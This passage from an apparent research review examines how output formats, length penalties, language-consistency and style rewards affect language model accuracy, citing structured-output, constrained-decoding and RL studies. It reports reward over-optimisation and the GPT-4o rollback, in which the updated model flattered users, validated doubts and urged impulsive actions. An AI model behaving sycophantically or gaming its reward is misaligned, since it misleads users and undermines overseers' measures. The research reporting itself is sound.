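A model that scores 80 per cent in free text and 74 per cent in JSON loses six percentage points of accuracy. The researchers tested ten models on competition maths, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing, with four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX). Six were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. The other four were closed models, available only through their companies' services.

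The tests on six open models compared four output formats, each with and without masking, against free text on three reasoning tasks, giving 144 comparisons. Accuracy was significantly lower than with free text in 72 of them and significantly higher in 4. It fell most often on maths, with significant losses in 40 of 48 comparisons. On science questions, only 7 of 48 comparisons showed a significant change in either direction, but that test had 198 questions while the others had 500 each, so a small loss would be harder to detect.

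Most of the loss in accuracy appeared before any masking. The open models averaged 61.5 per cent in free text, 57.3 per cent when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7 per cent when the decoder also enforced it. The request alone therefore accounts for 4.2 of the 5.8 points lost. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format that showed a significant effect, 36 already showed it with the prompt alone. A decoder that avoided the distortion from masking would therefore recover only a small part of the lost accuracy. Masking did raise the share of valid replies from 55.7 to 92.2 per cent.

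Asking for a format also tends to shorten the reply. Lee and colleagues found that 71 per cent of formatted replies were shorter than the free-text reply to the same question, and that correct answers were most likely to become wrong where the length changed most. About 24 per cent of correct free-text answers became wrong when the prompt asked for a format, but accuracy fell by only four points, so many other answers must have gone from wrong to right. Some of these changes are due to chance, but shortened reasoning is still a plausible cause of the net fall in accuracy.

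Writing also got worse. A judge model's rating of Qwen3-32B fell from 56.7 to 49.9 when the model had to write in LaTeX, a typesetting language full of commands. After the researchers removed the commands, the remaining prose was rated 48.9, so the markup itself did not cause the lower rating.

The closed models show that asking for a format need not reduce accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored slightly higher on average in the reasoning tasks when the prompt asked for a format, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok gained most on the logic puzzles, where a template with a field for reasoning seems to have made them work through the clues more reliably. Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether the companies trained for this robustness deliberately or it came with general improvements.

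GPT-5.4 nano did much worse when the decoder enforced a format other than JSON. Its maths score fell from 88.9 per cent in free text to about 29.5 per cent in enforced XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. GPT-5 nano scored 86.7 per cent with the same prompt and grammar. Lee and colleagues suggest that OpenAI trained the newer model mainly on JSON and that the skill didn't carry over to other formats. If so, this is closer to overfitting than to over-optimisation, since the model's accuracy in JSON did not fall.

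### Long schemas and spare capacity

A *schema* specifies which fields a JSON reply must contain and what may go in each. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that a schema hurts a model that has little capacity to spare, because keeping track of brackets, fields and quotation marks competes with reasoning.

Fan gave several models 100 of the hardest problems from a competition maths collection. The schema was long, with fields for the known values, the approach, a series of verified steps and the final answer. Because long instructions might reduce accuracy by themselves, Fan added a control prompt that asked for the same content in ordinary prose. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

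| Model | Short request to think step by step | Detailed request, prose | Detailed request, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The detailed request lowered Haiku's accuracy by 8 points in prose and by a further 28 in JSON, while Sonnet's hardly changed. The two models were about equally accurate with the short request, but on the problems that both solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665. Fan takes this as a sign that Sonnet had more spare capacity.

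Much of Haiku's loss can be explained by the token limit. Fan had limited replies to 2,048 tokens, and 49 per cent of Haiku's JSON replies hit that limit, nearly all of them with a wrong answer. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84.0 per cent in JSON, higher than its earlier score in the prose control. Fan reports no prose control at the higher limit, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 4.7-point gap is due to the format. GPT-4o-mini's results are better evidence that format and reasoning compete. None of its JSON replies hit the limit, and raising the limit increased its score only from 34 to 36 per cent.

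Sonnet may also be less steady than the table suggests. When Fan later repeated a test with the long schema, Sonnet scored 60 and 63 per cent, down from 93 per cent the first time, although its scores with shorter schemas hadn't changed. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic was serving the model. That may be right, but it's still unclear whether Sonnet had capacity to spare for this schema.

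Lee and colleagues found that Haiku lost nothing in JSON, but their schema had only a field for reasoning and a field for the answer. That simpler schema explains most of the difference between their result and Haiku's 36-point loss. When Fan tried a schema with a single reasoning field, Haiku scored 90.3 per cent, slightly above its free-text score in that experiment. It scored 86.0 per cent with a schema of structured steps and 55.3 per cent with the full schema. A developer can therefore avoid much of the loss by leaving out fields that no program will read.

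To test a stronger model, Fan gave 133 problems from the AIME competition to Claude Opus 4.7. It solved 96.2 per cent in free text and 91.0 per cent in JSON, a fall of 5.3 points based on unrounded figures. It solved ten problems only in free text and three only in JSON. If the format made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 9 per cent of the time. The result therefore doesn't prove that JSON reduces accuracy, but it is a reason to test strong models on harder problems. Accuracy also fell by 4.0 points on graduate-level science questions, but this was even weaker evidence.

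### When masking is harmless

Fan didn't test masking, but Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that it cannot lower accuracy when the mask applies only to the final answer and the grammar allows the right answer. Their proof holds fixed the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning that the model has already written.

Let y be the right answer, made up of T tokens, and let Z₁ to Z_T be the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step along the way to y. Masking divides the probability of each token in y by the Z for that step, so

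P_masked(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

No Z can exceed 1, so the right answer is at least as likely as before. It becomes more likely if the model would have given any probability to a forbidden token along the way. A decoder that always takes the most likely token is also at least as likely to give the right answer, because a token that is already the most likely stays so when other tokens are removed.

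The proof counts exactly one string as right, and this condition can determine whether masking raises or lowers accuracy. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that is about to answer "89,000" when the grammar forbids commas. Blocked from writing the comma, it might write "890000". Suppose that after "89" the model would continue with ",000" 60 per cent of the time, "000" 30 per cent of the time and "0000" 10 per cent of the time. Masking the comma raises accuracy from 30 to 75 per cent if only "89000" counts as right, but lowers it from 90 to 75 per cent if the scorer also accepts "89,000", as a person would.

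This difference in scoring affects the results. Models often wrap JSON in a code fence, a pair of markers that tells a chat window to display text as code. Nguyen and colleagues counted such replies as failures because neither the prompt nor the grammar allowed for them. On school maths problems, only 0.2 per cent of replies from Google's Gemma 2 9B model could be read as the required JSON. The model scored 0 without masking and 86.7 per cent with it, so it could evidently do the maths. Lee and colleagues searched for the answer even in replies they couldn't read as the required format, so their figures depend less on this kind of failure.

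Faulty decoding software can also block the right answer, even when the developer's schema allows it. Geng and colleagues tested four open-source masking programs on 45 categories of schema features. Outlines blocked valid output in 16 of the categories, and Llamacpp did so in 18.

The guarantee does not apply when the mask also covers the reasoning. Such a mask can remove good lines of reasoning along with bad ones, and Nguyen and colleagues describe its effect as indeterminate. They tried forcing models to begin with the words "Let's think step by step". This generally helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on the 2026 AIME by 6.6 points. Lee and colleagues found that masking lowered scores by a further 1.6 points in their single-pass tests. This is compatible with the proof because the models wrote their reasoning in a field inside the masked reply.

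In experiments that kept the prompt and format the same, masking mostly helped or made no difference. Geng and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answered 80.1 per cent of school maths problems correctly without masking and between 81.6 and 83.8 per cent with it, depending on the masking program. Nguyen and colleagues got their most consistent gains by restricting the answer's content as well as its format. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names, reasoning freely before answering in JSON. Enforcing the JSON alone left Llama 3 8B's accuracy at 53.6 per cent, and also requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0 per cent.

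### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

Masking did not remove the difference between reasoning inside JSON and reasoning in free text. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model Nguyen and colleagues tested, got 63.4 per cent of school maths problems right when it reasoned inside JSON and 75.8 per cent when it reasoned freely and then gave only the answer in JSON. The decoder enforced the format and the type of answer in both cases.

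The order matters because a model generates each token based on the ones before it, so reasoning can improve an answer only if the format leaves room for it before the answer. GPT-4o scored 17.0 per cent on Fan's hard maths problems when the schema had only an answer field, and 58.7 per cent when it also had a reasoning field. When Fan required GPT-4o-mini to reply only by calling a software function, the model sent an answer with no working and scored 10 per cent, compared with 60 per cent in free text.

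A reasoning field lets the model work towards its answer, but it still has to reason and produce a valid format at the same time. Separating the two jobs recovers most of the lost accuracy. In one approach, the model answers in free text, then converts that answer into the format in a second request. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly lowered it in 2, although it used roughly twice as many tokens. Fan got a similar result with a single prompt to reason first and format afterwards. Haiku recovered 80 per cent of its lost accuracy and GPT-4o-mini recovered 87 per cent.

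Models that can write hidden reasoning before their visible reply can also separate the task from the format by themselves. The prompt still mentions the format, but the model has a solution to copy from when it starts on the JSON. Less than 3 per cent of the sentences in the hidden reasoning mentioned the format. Switching this reasoning on improved 43 of the 72 comparisons but made 11 worse, mostly on logic puzzles. It did not close the gap in writing, perhaps because the user wants the prose itself, so the model cannot finish the work before it starts on the format. Writing free text and then converting it recovered part of that loss.

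These gains probably overstate the harm that formats do. Qwen3-8B scored 7 points higher on science questions in two steps than in free text, so the second step must have done more than undo the damage. It may have given the model a chance to correct itself or made the answer easier for the scoring program to find. Even so, in two steps these models could often give a correct answer in the required format, so most of the format tax doesn't come from the format itself. It isn't over-optimisation either, since nobody trained the models between the two conditions.

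### Format rewards in training

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone, using GRPO. The reward was an equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward for putting the reasoning between two tags. The prompt told the model to reason first and then answer. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

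DeepSeek reports no matching run without the format reward, so we can't tell from this result whether the reward reduced accuracy. There are reasons to expect that any loss was small. The format doesn't restrict how the model reasons, puts the reasoning before the answer, and is easy to satisfy. Once all the replies sampled for a question have the tags, the format reward no longer affects training, although GRPO can magnify its effect when some replies lack them.

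Weighting the accuracy and format rewards equally could do more harm early in training. If each reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a wrong answer with the required tags earns as much as a right answer without them.

Valid JSON for a complicated schema is much harder to produce than a pair of tags. In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 schemas and trained two Llama models to write JSON that fitted them. One missing bracket makes a whole reply invalid, so a checker that only passed or failed each reply would have given the models little to learn from. The researchers therefore rewarded the share of correct tokens and added a reward model's score. They also let the models plan the structure in comments before each part of the JSON, and the checker ignored these comments. In a short trial with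 the smaller model, the comments raised the share of valid replies from 31.2 to 44.9 per cent.

The table compares this training with supervised fine-tuning on example replies. The last three columns give accuracy on school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH-500) and general knowledge (MMLU), with every answer inside a schema.

| Model | Valid JSON (%) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
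| Llama-3.1 8B, before | 36.5 | 95.9 | 85.6 | 71.8 |
| after fine-tuning | 60.6 | 89.5 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
| after reinforcement learning | 79.7 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 70.7 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, before | 28.5 | 81.0 | 35.4 | 62.4 |
| after fine-tuning | 56.5 | 82.9 | 44.4 | 61.5 |
| after reinforcement learning | 72.5 | 84.2 | 43.2 | 58.0 |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the share of valid JSON but had mixed effects on accuracy. The larger model lost 5 points on school maths and the smaller one gained 3. Both gained on competition maths and lost on general knowledge. None of these changes resembles the collapse that followed training on word counts and keywords. One reason may be that the training tasks asked only for valid JSON, so the models couldn't earn reward by neglecting a separate question.

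These figures are also a poor test for over-optimisation. An invalid reply counts as wrong, so a model that learns to write valid JSON can score higher even if its reasoning has stayed the same or got worse. Testing the models in free text before and after training would separate changes in reasoning from changes in formatting. The larger model's result on competition maths is also questionable, because its score before training was twice the 41.4 per cent that Lu and colleagues report for GPT-4o on the same test.

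### Rewarding a single language

DeepSeek's R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one piece of reasoning. To make the released R1 model's reasoning easier to read, DeepSeek added a *language-consistency reward* equal to the fraction of its words that are in the intended language.

DeepSeek added the consistency reward directly to the others. If a correct answer earns 1, raising average consistency from 0.9 to 1.0 adds as much to the average reward as raising accuracy by 10 percentage points, before GRPO rescales the rewards. A model could therefore increase its total reward while getting more answers wrong.

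To measure the language reward's effects, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it for about 5,000 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that language consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward and stayed stable with it. Maths accuracy was comparable in the two runs, and programming accuracy was slightly lower with the reward. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no exact figure for the loss. The graph of programming scores runs only from 38 to 50 per cent, so a slight gap is probably a few points at most.

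This is the most direct evidence that rewarding a constraint on form can reduce accuracy, because the two runs differed only in the reward. But it covers only one model and one weight, and shows a small effect on one of two tests. DeepSeek also knowingly accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read. That makes it an intended trade-off, unless a smaller weight would have kept the reasoning just as readable with less loss of accuracy, which the comparison did not test.

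The loss of accuracy can be larger when the required language isn't the model's strongest. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason and answer in the language of the question. When the researchers removed the language-consistency reward, accuracy rose, but the model answered every question in English. A user who asked in another language might not be able to read the more accurate answer, so the researchers also use a score that combines accuracy with language consistency. That score fell when they removed a different reward based on the model's own English answers, which suggests that a model can carry over some of its English ability to other languages without switching to English.

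### The effect of the weight

None of these training studies varies the weight of a format reward and measures held-out accuracy at each setting. DeepSeek and *Think Natively* compare training with and without a language reward, and Lu and colleagues report one way of combining their rewards. Liu and colleagues tried several weights in the GDPO experiments, but those weights were for a length limit. Comparing training with and without a reward can show that the reward lowers accuracy, but not whether accuracy stays steady at low weights and falls at higher ones.

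A better experiment would train copies of one model with several weights on the format reward, including zero, and track accuracy throughout. It would test each copy in free text and in the required format, and accept a right answer however the model wrote it. If accuracy fell in both, the reward would have damaged the model's reasoning. If it fell only in the required format, asking the model to reason first and format afterwards might recover the loss without retraining.

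## Length limits and style

Researchers have run for length the experiment that is missing for output formats, in which copies of one model train with different weights on the constraint. Length can also go wrong in both directions. Training on human preferences tends to make answers too long, while penalties that developers add to save computation can make a model's reasoning too short. (Program-checked rewards can also shorten answers when nobody asked for brevity, as the one-word chapter "China" showed.)

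### Why answers grew longer

People who compare two chatbot replies often pick the longer one, and a reward model trained on their choices learns to reward length itself. Singhal and colleagues documented this bias in early work on RLHF and found that a reward for length alone could improve a model's ratings. Kim and Seo trained for longer in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) and got a different result.

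Their simplest reward was the number of words divided by 100, so every extra hundred words added a point, whatever the user had asked. They trained a model based on Llama 2 7B with this reward and used a 34-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell, while the length reward kept rising. Singhal and colleagues had trained for at most 400 steps, so they probably stopped before the decline.

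Kim and Seo then looked for a formula that would keep the gold score rising. Multiplying the length reward by the share of distinct three-word sequences discouraged repetition but only made the fall smaller. Also multiplying by a relevance score prevented the steep drop. Their final version rewarded length only on open-ended questions, such as "How can I make a good first impression?" For questions with a fixed answer, such as the number of films in the *Fast and Furious* series, it rewarded similarity to a reference answer. With this version, the gold score rose throughout training.

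Using relevance without length did not work either, so length is partly a real signal of quality. Fuller answers to open questions are often better, at least by the gold model's scores, which may themselves give too much weight to length.

That helps explain why correcting for length does not fully solve the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested such a correction in direct preference optimisation (DPO). They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with and without a length penalty. They then recorded how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones at each KL divergence from the reference model.

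The correction moved this frontier but did not remove over-optimisation. With and without it, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and Rafailov and colleagues thought the correction might make the problem worse. At low KL divergence, the corrected model won less often than the uncorrected one, although it did better once the comparison was adjusted for length. The experiment covers only one correction and one model size, but it shows that training exploited features other than length.

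Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well length alone predicted a DPO model's implicit reward, which is proportional to the log of the trained model's probability for a reply divided by the reference model's. Length predicted this reward better in smaller models and in models that a tight KL limit had kept close to the reference model. They suggest that when a model's size or KL limit restricts what it can learn, it learns simple features first. If so, a tighter KL limit makes the model change less overall, but a larger share of that change is in length.

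### Two ways to penalise long reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and each token requires computation. A 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek wrote more than a page in response to "How much is 1+1?" Developers therefore penalise length during reinforcement learning.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalise only correct answers. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

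1 − α × σ((length − mean) / standard deviation).

The mean and standard deviation come from the lengths of the model's correct answers to the same question, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps the result to between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length scores 0.90, one a standard deviation shorter scores about 0.95, and one a standard deviation longer scores about 0.85. Because α is below 1, even a very long correct answer scores higher than a wrong one.

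Arora and Zanette prove that this penalty does not reduce accuracy in an idealised setting, where a model can produce a correct answer to every question and training can give it any distribution over answers. The best policy in that setting always gives the shortest correct answer. A real model can't predict with certainty which attempts will succeed. Suppose that it is right 90 per cent of the time with long reasoning and 80 per cent with short reasoning, and that its correct answers are evenly split between the two. The average reward is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.73α) for long reasoning and 0.8 × (1 − 0.27α) for short reasoning. Once α exceeds about 0.23, short reasoning has the higher average reward, so training favours it and accuracy falls by ten percentage points, even though no wrong answer scores higher than a correct one.

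Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length. They add an instruction such as "Think for 1024 tokens" to each question, and the reward is

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − α × |target length − actual length|,

with α = 0.0003. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3, so a correct answer that misses by more than about 3,333 tokens scores lower than a wrong answer of exactly the right length. The formula penalises short answers too, which means the model has to keep writing after it has solved an easy problem.

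A later stage of training treats the target as a maximum. Wrong answers then score 0, and correct ones score α × (target length − actual length) + 0.5, limited to between 0 and 1. If α is again 0.0003, a correct answer scores 0.5 at the limit, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens under and 0.2 if it is 1,000 tokens over. The gradual slope matters because a hard cut-off would give the same zero to an answer slightly over the limit and one far over it.

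### What shorter reasoning costs

A mild length penalty can shorten reasoning considerably with little loss of accuracy. Arora and Zanette trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with four values of α, the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.1, the average length of its reasoning on MATH, a competition maths test, fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by 1 point. With α = 0.2, the average length on the harder AIME 2024 fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by 2 points. The strongest penalty, 0.4, caused a larger drop in accuracy. They think this happened because the answers shortened too quickly for the model to adapt.

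These figures probably understate the harm done by the penalties, because they compare each trained model with the original. On the training problems, accuracy rose under weaker penalties but stayed at its starting level under the strongest ones, so part of the harm was lost improvement.

The same researchers left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can make a weak penalty affect training as much as a strong one. When they added it back, both length and accuracy dropped sharply.

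In the L1 experiments, following an exact length target lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score by about 1 point, with most of the drop on AIME. Treating the target as a maximum did not lower the score. Aggarwal and Welleck compared L1 with a version of the same model that had itself been trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens, down from 24,000 in the original. The comparison therefore isolates the loss from obeying a length instruction and leaves out most of the loss from reasoning briefly.

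In the same study, L1's accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of its answer length, so each doubling of the token budget added a similar number of points. Words associated with checking and correcting were about twice as frequent, relative to length, in answers of 4,096 tokens as in answers of 512, so a model on a small budget seems to check its work less. Training a model to meet short budgets still worked much better than cutting its reasoning off from outside. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 beat S1, which often stops a model mid-argument, by 20 to 25 percentage points.

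Leng and colleagues, whose CONCUR method adjusts secondary rewards to agree with the main task, compare results at three weights. Their length reward is 1 up to a reference length, then falls, reaching zero at twice that length. With a reference of 1,000 tokens, a 1,500-token answer gets a reward of 0.75 and a 2,000-token answer gets zero. The table shows accuracy after training with GDPO, which standardises each reward separately.

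| Starting model | Test | Weight 1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2024 | 9.1 | 14.6 | 23.4 |
| | MATH-500 | 79.3 | 81.8 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2024 | 21.4 | 19.3 | 27.9 |
| | MATH-500 | 83.0 | 84.1 | 90.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT | AIME 2024 | 27.8 | 29.6 | 38.3 |
| | MATH-500 | 85.2 | 87.0 | 90.9 |

Compared with training without the reward, training at its full weight lowered the three models' AIME scores by 24 to 61 per cent, but lowered their scores on the easier MATH-500 by only 6 to 8 per cent. The reference length may explain part of this. For most questions, Leng and colleagues set it to the average length of the model's own correct answers before training, so the reward discouraged a model from learning to reason for longer than it already did. The weights also applied to secondary rewards on code, instructions and writing, which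 could have had some influence, but length was the only secondary reward on the maths problems.

Poor training can account for some of the accuracy lost to length penalties. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, used the simplest penalty, cutting off any answer that reaches a fixed limit. They argue that others lost accuracy because of inadequate optimisation, not because the penalty was too simple. After changing how training normalises rewards and selects questions, among other things, they cut output length by more than 70 per cent and exceeded the accuracy of all the earlier methods they compared.

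### When longer reasoning also hurts

Removing a length penalty doesn't always give the best accuracy. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models with several length penalties, each at a range of strengths, and kept the rest of the training the same. In many settings, accuracy rose with average answer length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7 per cent with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version trained without a penalty scored 19.5 per cent with more than 12,000.

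AIME has only 30 problems, so a five-point gap is between one and two problems. The pattern also appeared on other maths tests and in programming, which makes it more convincing than the AIME result alone. For the most thoroughly tested model, it held when Nohara and colleagues gave every version the same computing time, and when they doubled the maximum answer length at test time. Their smallest Qwen model is a partial exception, since it did about as well with no penalty as with the best penalty.

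Longer reasoning did improve the answer that a model gave most often, but it also made the model's answers more scattered. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. With short reasoning, it gets the first right nine times. It gets the second right three times but gives one particular wrong answer five times. With long reasoning, it gets the first right six times and the second five times, and its wrong answers are all different. Its overall accuracy has fallen from 60 to 55 per cent, but its most common answer is now right on both questions instead of one. In most of the settings where accuracy stopped rising, Nohara and colleagues found that the most common answer improved while the answers became more scattered. A developer who samples many answers and takes the most common one can therefore benefit from longer reasoning than a developer who samples only one.

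The best length also depends on the test. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four maths tests, the accuracy of both Qwen models kept rising up to the longest answers in the experiment. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 13.3 to 21.5 per cent. A length penalty tuned on AIME 2024 would have lowered that model's accuracy on AIME 2025.

### Penalties that adapt to difficulty

A fixed penalty per token can make giving up on a hard problem earn more reward than attempting it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and training subtracts α for each token whether or not the answer is correct. A model that solves a problem with probability p by writing L tokens earns p − αL on average. An immediate wrong answer earns about zero, so attempting the problem gives more reward only if α is below p/L. For an easy problem with p = 0.9 and L = 1,000, the limit is 0.0009. For a hard one with p = 0.1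 and L = 10,000, it is 0.00001, 90 times lower. *PACE* (2026) derives the simpler limit 1/L for a solution that is sure to be correct, and concludes that any single α will either cause collapse on hard tasks or have too little effect on easy ones. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes the same dilemma.

The usual remedy is to weaken the penalty on questions that the model often gets wrong. In a method called ALP, which Nohara and colleagues included in their tests, the reward is

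(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − β × length × accuracy,

where accuracy is the share of the sampled answers to that question that are correct, with a small minimum. An attempt then earns p − βpL on average. The p cancels out of the condition, so β only has to stay below 1/L. The limits for the easy and hard problems become 0.001 and 0.0001, which differ by a factor of 10 instead of 90.

Other methods vary when the length penalty applies and how large it is. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) applies a penalty only as an answer nears the maximum length. For correct answers, it multiplies the penalty by the solve rate raised to a power. With a power of 1, a correct answer to a question the model solves in two of eight attempts gets a quarter of the full penalty. *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026) applies the penalty only when the model's accuracy on a question is above its past level, and caps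 it at 0.9 so that a correct answer still scores higher than a wrong one.

GRPO can undo such adjustments because it divides by the standard deviation of each question's rewards, which cancels any factor that the developer applies to all of them. With eight answers to a question, the standard deviation of correct-or-wrong rewards is 0.33 whether one answer is correct or seven are, so GRPO applies the same scaling to questions that the model nearly always fails and those it nearly always solves. *ExpThink* (2026) divides by the number of correct answers instead. Hard questions then produce larger updates, which mostly reward correctness, and brevity dominates only on easy questions.

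The benefit of the adaptation is less clear. When Nohara and colleagues compared ALP with Arora and Zanette's penalty and a third method on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, all three gave similar curves of accuracy against length. Arora and Zanette's method already adapts to some extent, since it compares each answer only with other answers to the same question. With α = 0.2, it used 77 per cent fewer tokens than training without a penalty on school maths, but only 22 per cent fewer on AIME. None of the three methods uses the simplest penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount per token, so the comparison cannot show how much better they are than that penalty.

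Researchers also disagree about whether to penalise the length of wrong answers, as ALP does. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes an earlier method, Short-RL, in which penalising the length of only correct answers made training more stable, for reasons that remained unclear. But Nohara and colleagues found that answers grew longer when they sampled 16 answers and trained on the 8 shortest. They suspect that the model never learned to avoid long wrong answers, because the method had removed them from training.

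### Separating style from content

Tone, markdown, confidence and friendliness can affect a reward much as length does. Raters notice them quickly, whereas checking a fact takes work. Kim and Seo cite earlier studies in which crowdworkers often chose replies for surface qualities such as conciseness and specificity, while experts looked more at accuracy and completeness. They also cite findings that assertive wording swayed people's judgements. A reward model trained on such choices could score a confident wrong answer above a hesitant correct one.

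A controlled test of a reward model's bias toward a style takes one reply, rewrites it in another style with the same content, and scores both versions. Comparing friendly replies with unfriendly ones cannot measure this bias, because the friendly replies may also be better. Suppose the only change is to turn paragraphs into bullet points, and the score rises by 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model predicts that people will choose the bulleted version about 62 per cent of the time.

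Changing style without changing content is harder for some styles than for others. Text can be reformatted as bullet points with every word kept, but a more confident version of "This is probably a virus" has to drop "probably", which changes the claim. A friendlier version may add a sentence of reassurance, so if it scores higher, the reason could partly be its length. Experimenters can reduce these problems by matching the lengths of the two versions and having people check that both make the same claims.

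Even a clean result shows only the reward model's bias. To learn whether training exploits that bias, researchers must also train copies of a model with and without the style reward, then judge the content of their answers separately from the style. OpenAI has published accounts of two style problems in ChatGPT, but neither describes a full test of this kind. Both are reconstructions based on internal evidence that outsiders cannot check.

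### The GPT-4o rollback

On Friday 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

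The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies.

Adding a new reward can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. In an invented example, an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply scores higher on the primary reward alone. If the developer adds the ratings with a weight of 0.5, both replies total 1.05, and at any higher weight the flattering reply scores higher.

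Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which cover areas such as maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results mostly looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI relied on the evaluation and trial results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

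The user trial was a poor safeguard because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. OpenAI doesn't spell out this reason. A model that had learned to earn approval by flattery would do well on those ratings, so they were not a held-out measure of whether its replies were good for users. The testers' impressions were vaguer but came from outside the training signal.

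OpenAI wrote in a shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that trying to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's admission that "we focused too much on short-term feedback". Both explanations are plausible and fit what is known about over-optimisation. But OpenAI called its fuller account an early assessment, and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It reported no reward weights, sycophancy scores, or comparison with a model trained on everything except the user ratings. The case is good evidence that the tests missed a serious fault, but weaker evidence that the added reward caused it.

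### Goblins

OpenAI had better evidence when it traced a verbal habit to a style reward in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's replies rose by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, mostly in metaphors.

The first clue was an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. It produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, so Nerdy replies averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other replies. The prompt alone might have caused this, so OpenAI also examined the rewards by comparing replies to the same training task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to be higher for replies containing either word.

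This audit holds the task fixed but not the rest of the reply. Replies that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word in the same reply and scoring it again would isolate the word's effect.

The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, the only setting in which it was rewarded. OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. Developers often reuse a model's replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which can pass a habit on to the next model. OpenAI found many examples containing the habit in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

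In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured the creatures, and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already begun training, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress these mentions.

OpenAI reports no fall in the replies' accuracy or usefulness, so the goblins are clearer evidence of a misdirected style reward than of harm to the main task. One goblin in an answer can be charming, but a reward model that scores replies one at a time cannot detect that the same joke has appeared in thousands of others.

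## Safety training: refused harmless requests and lost ability

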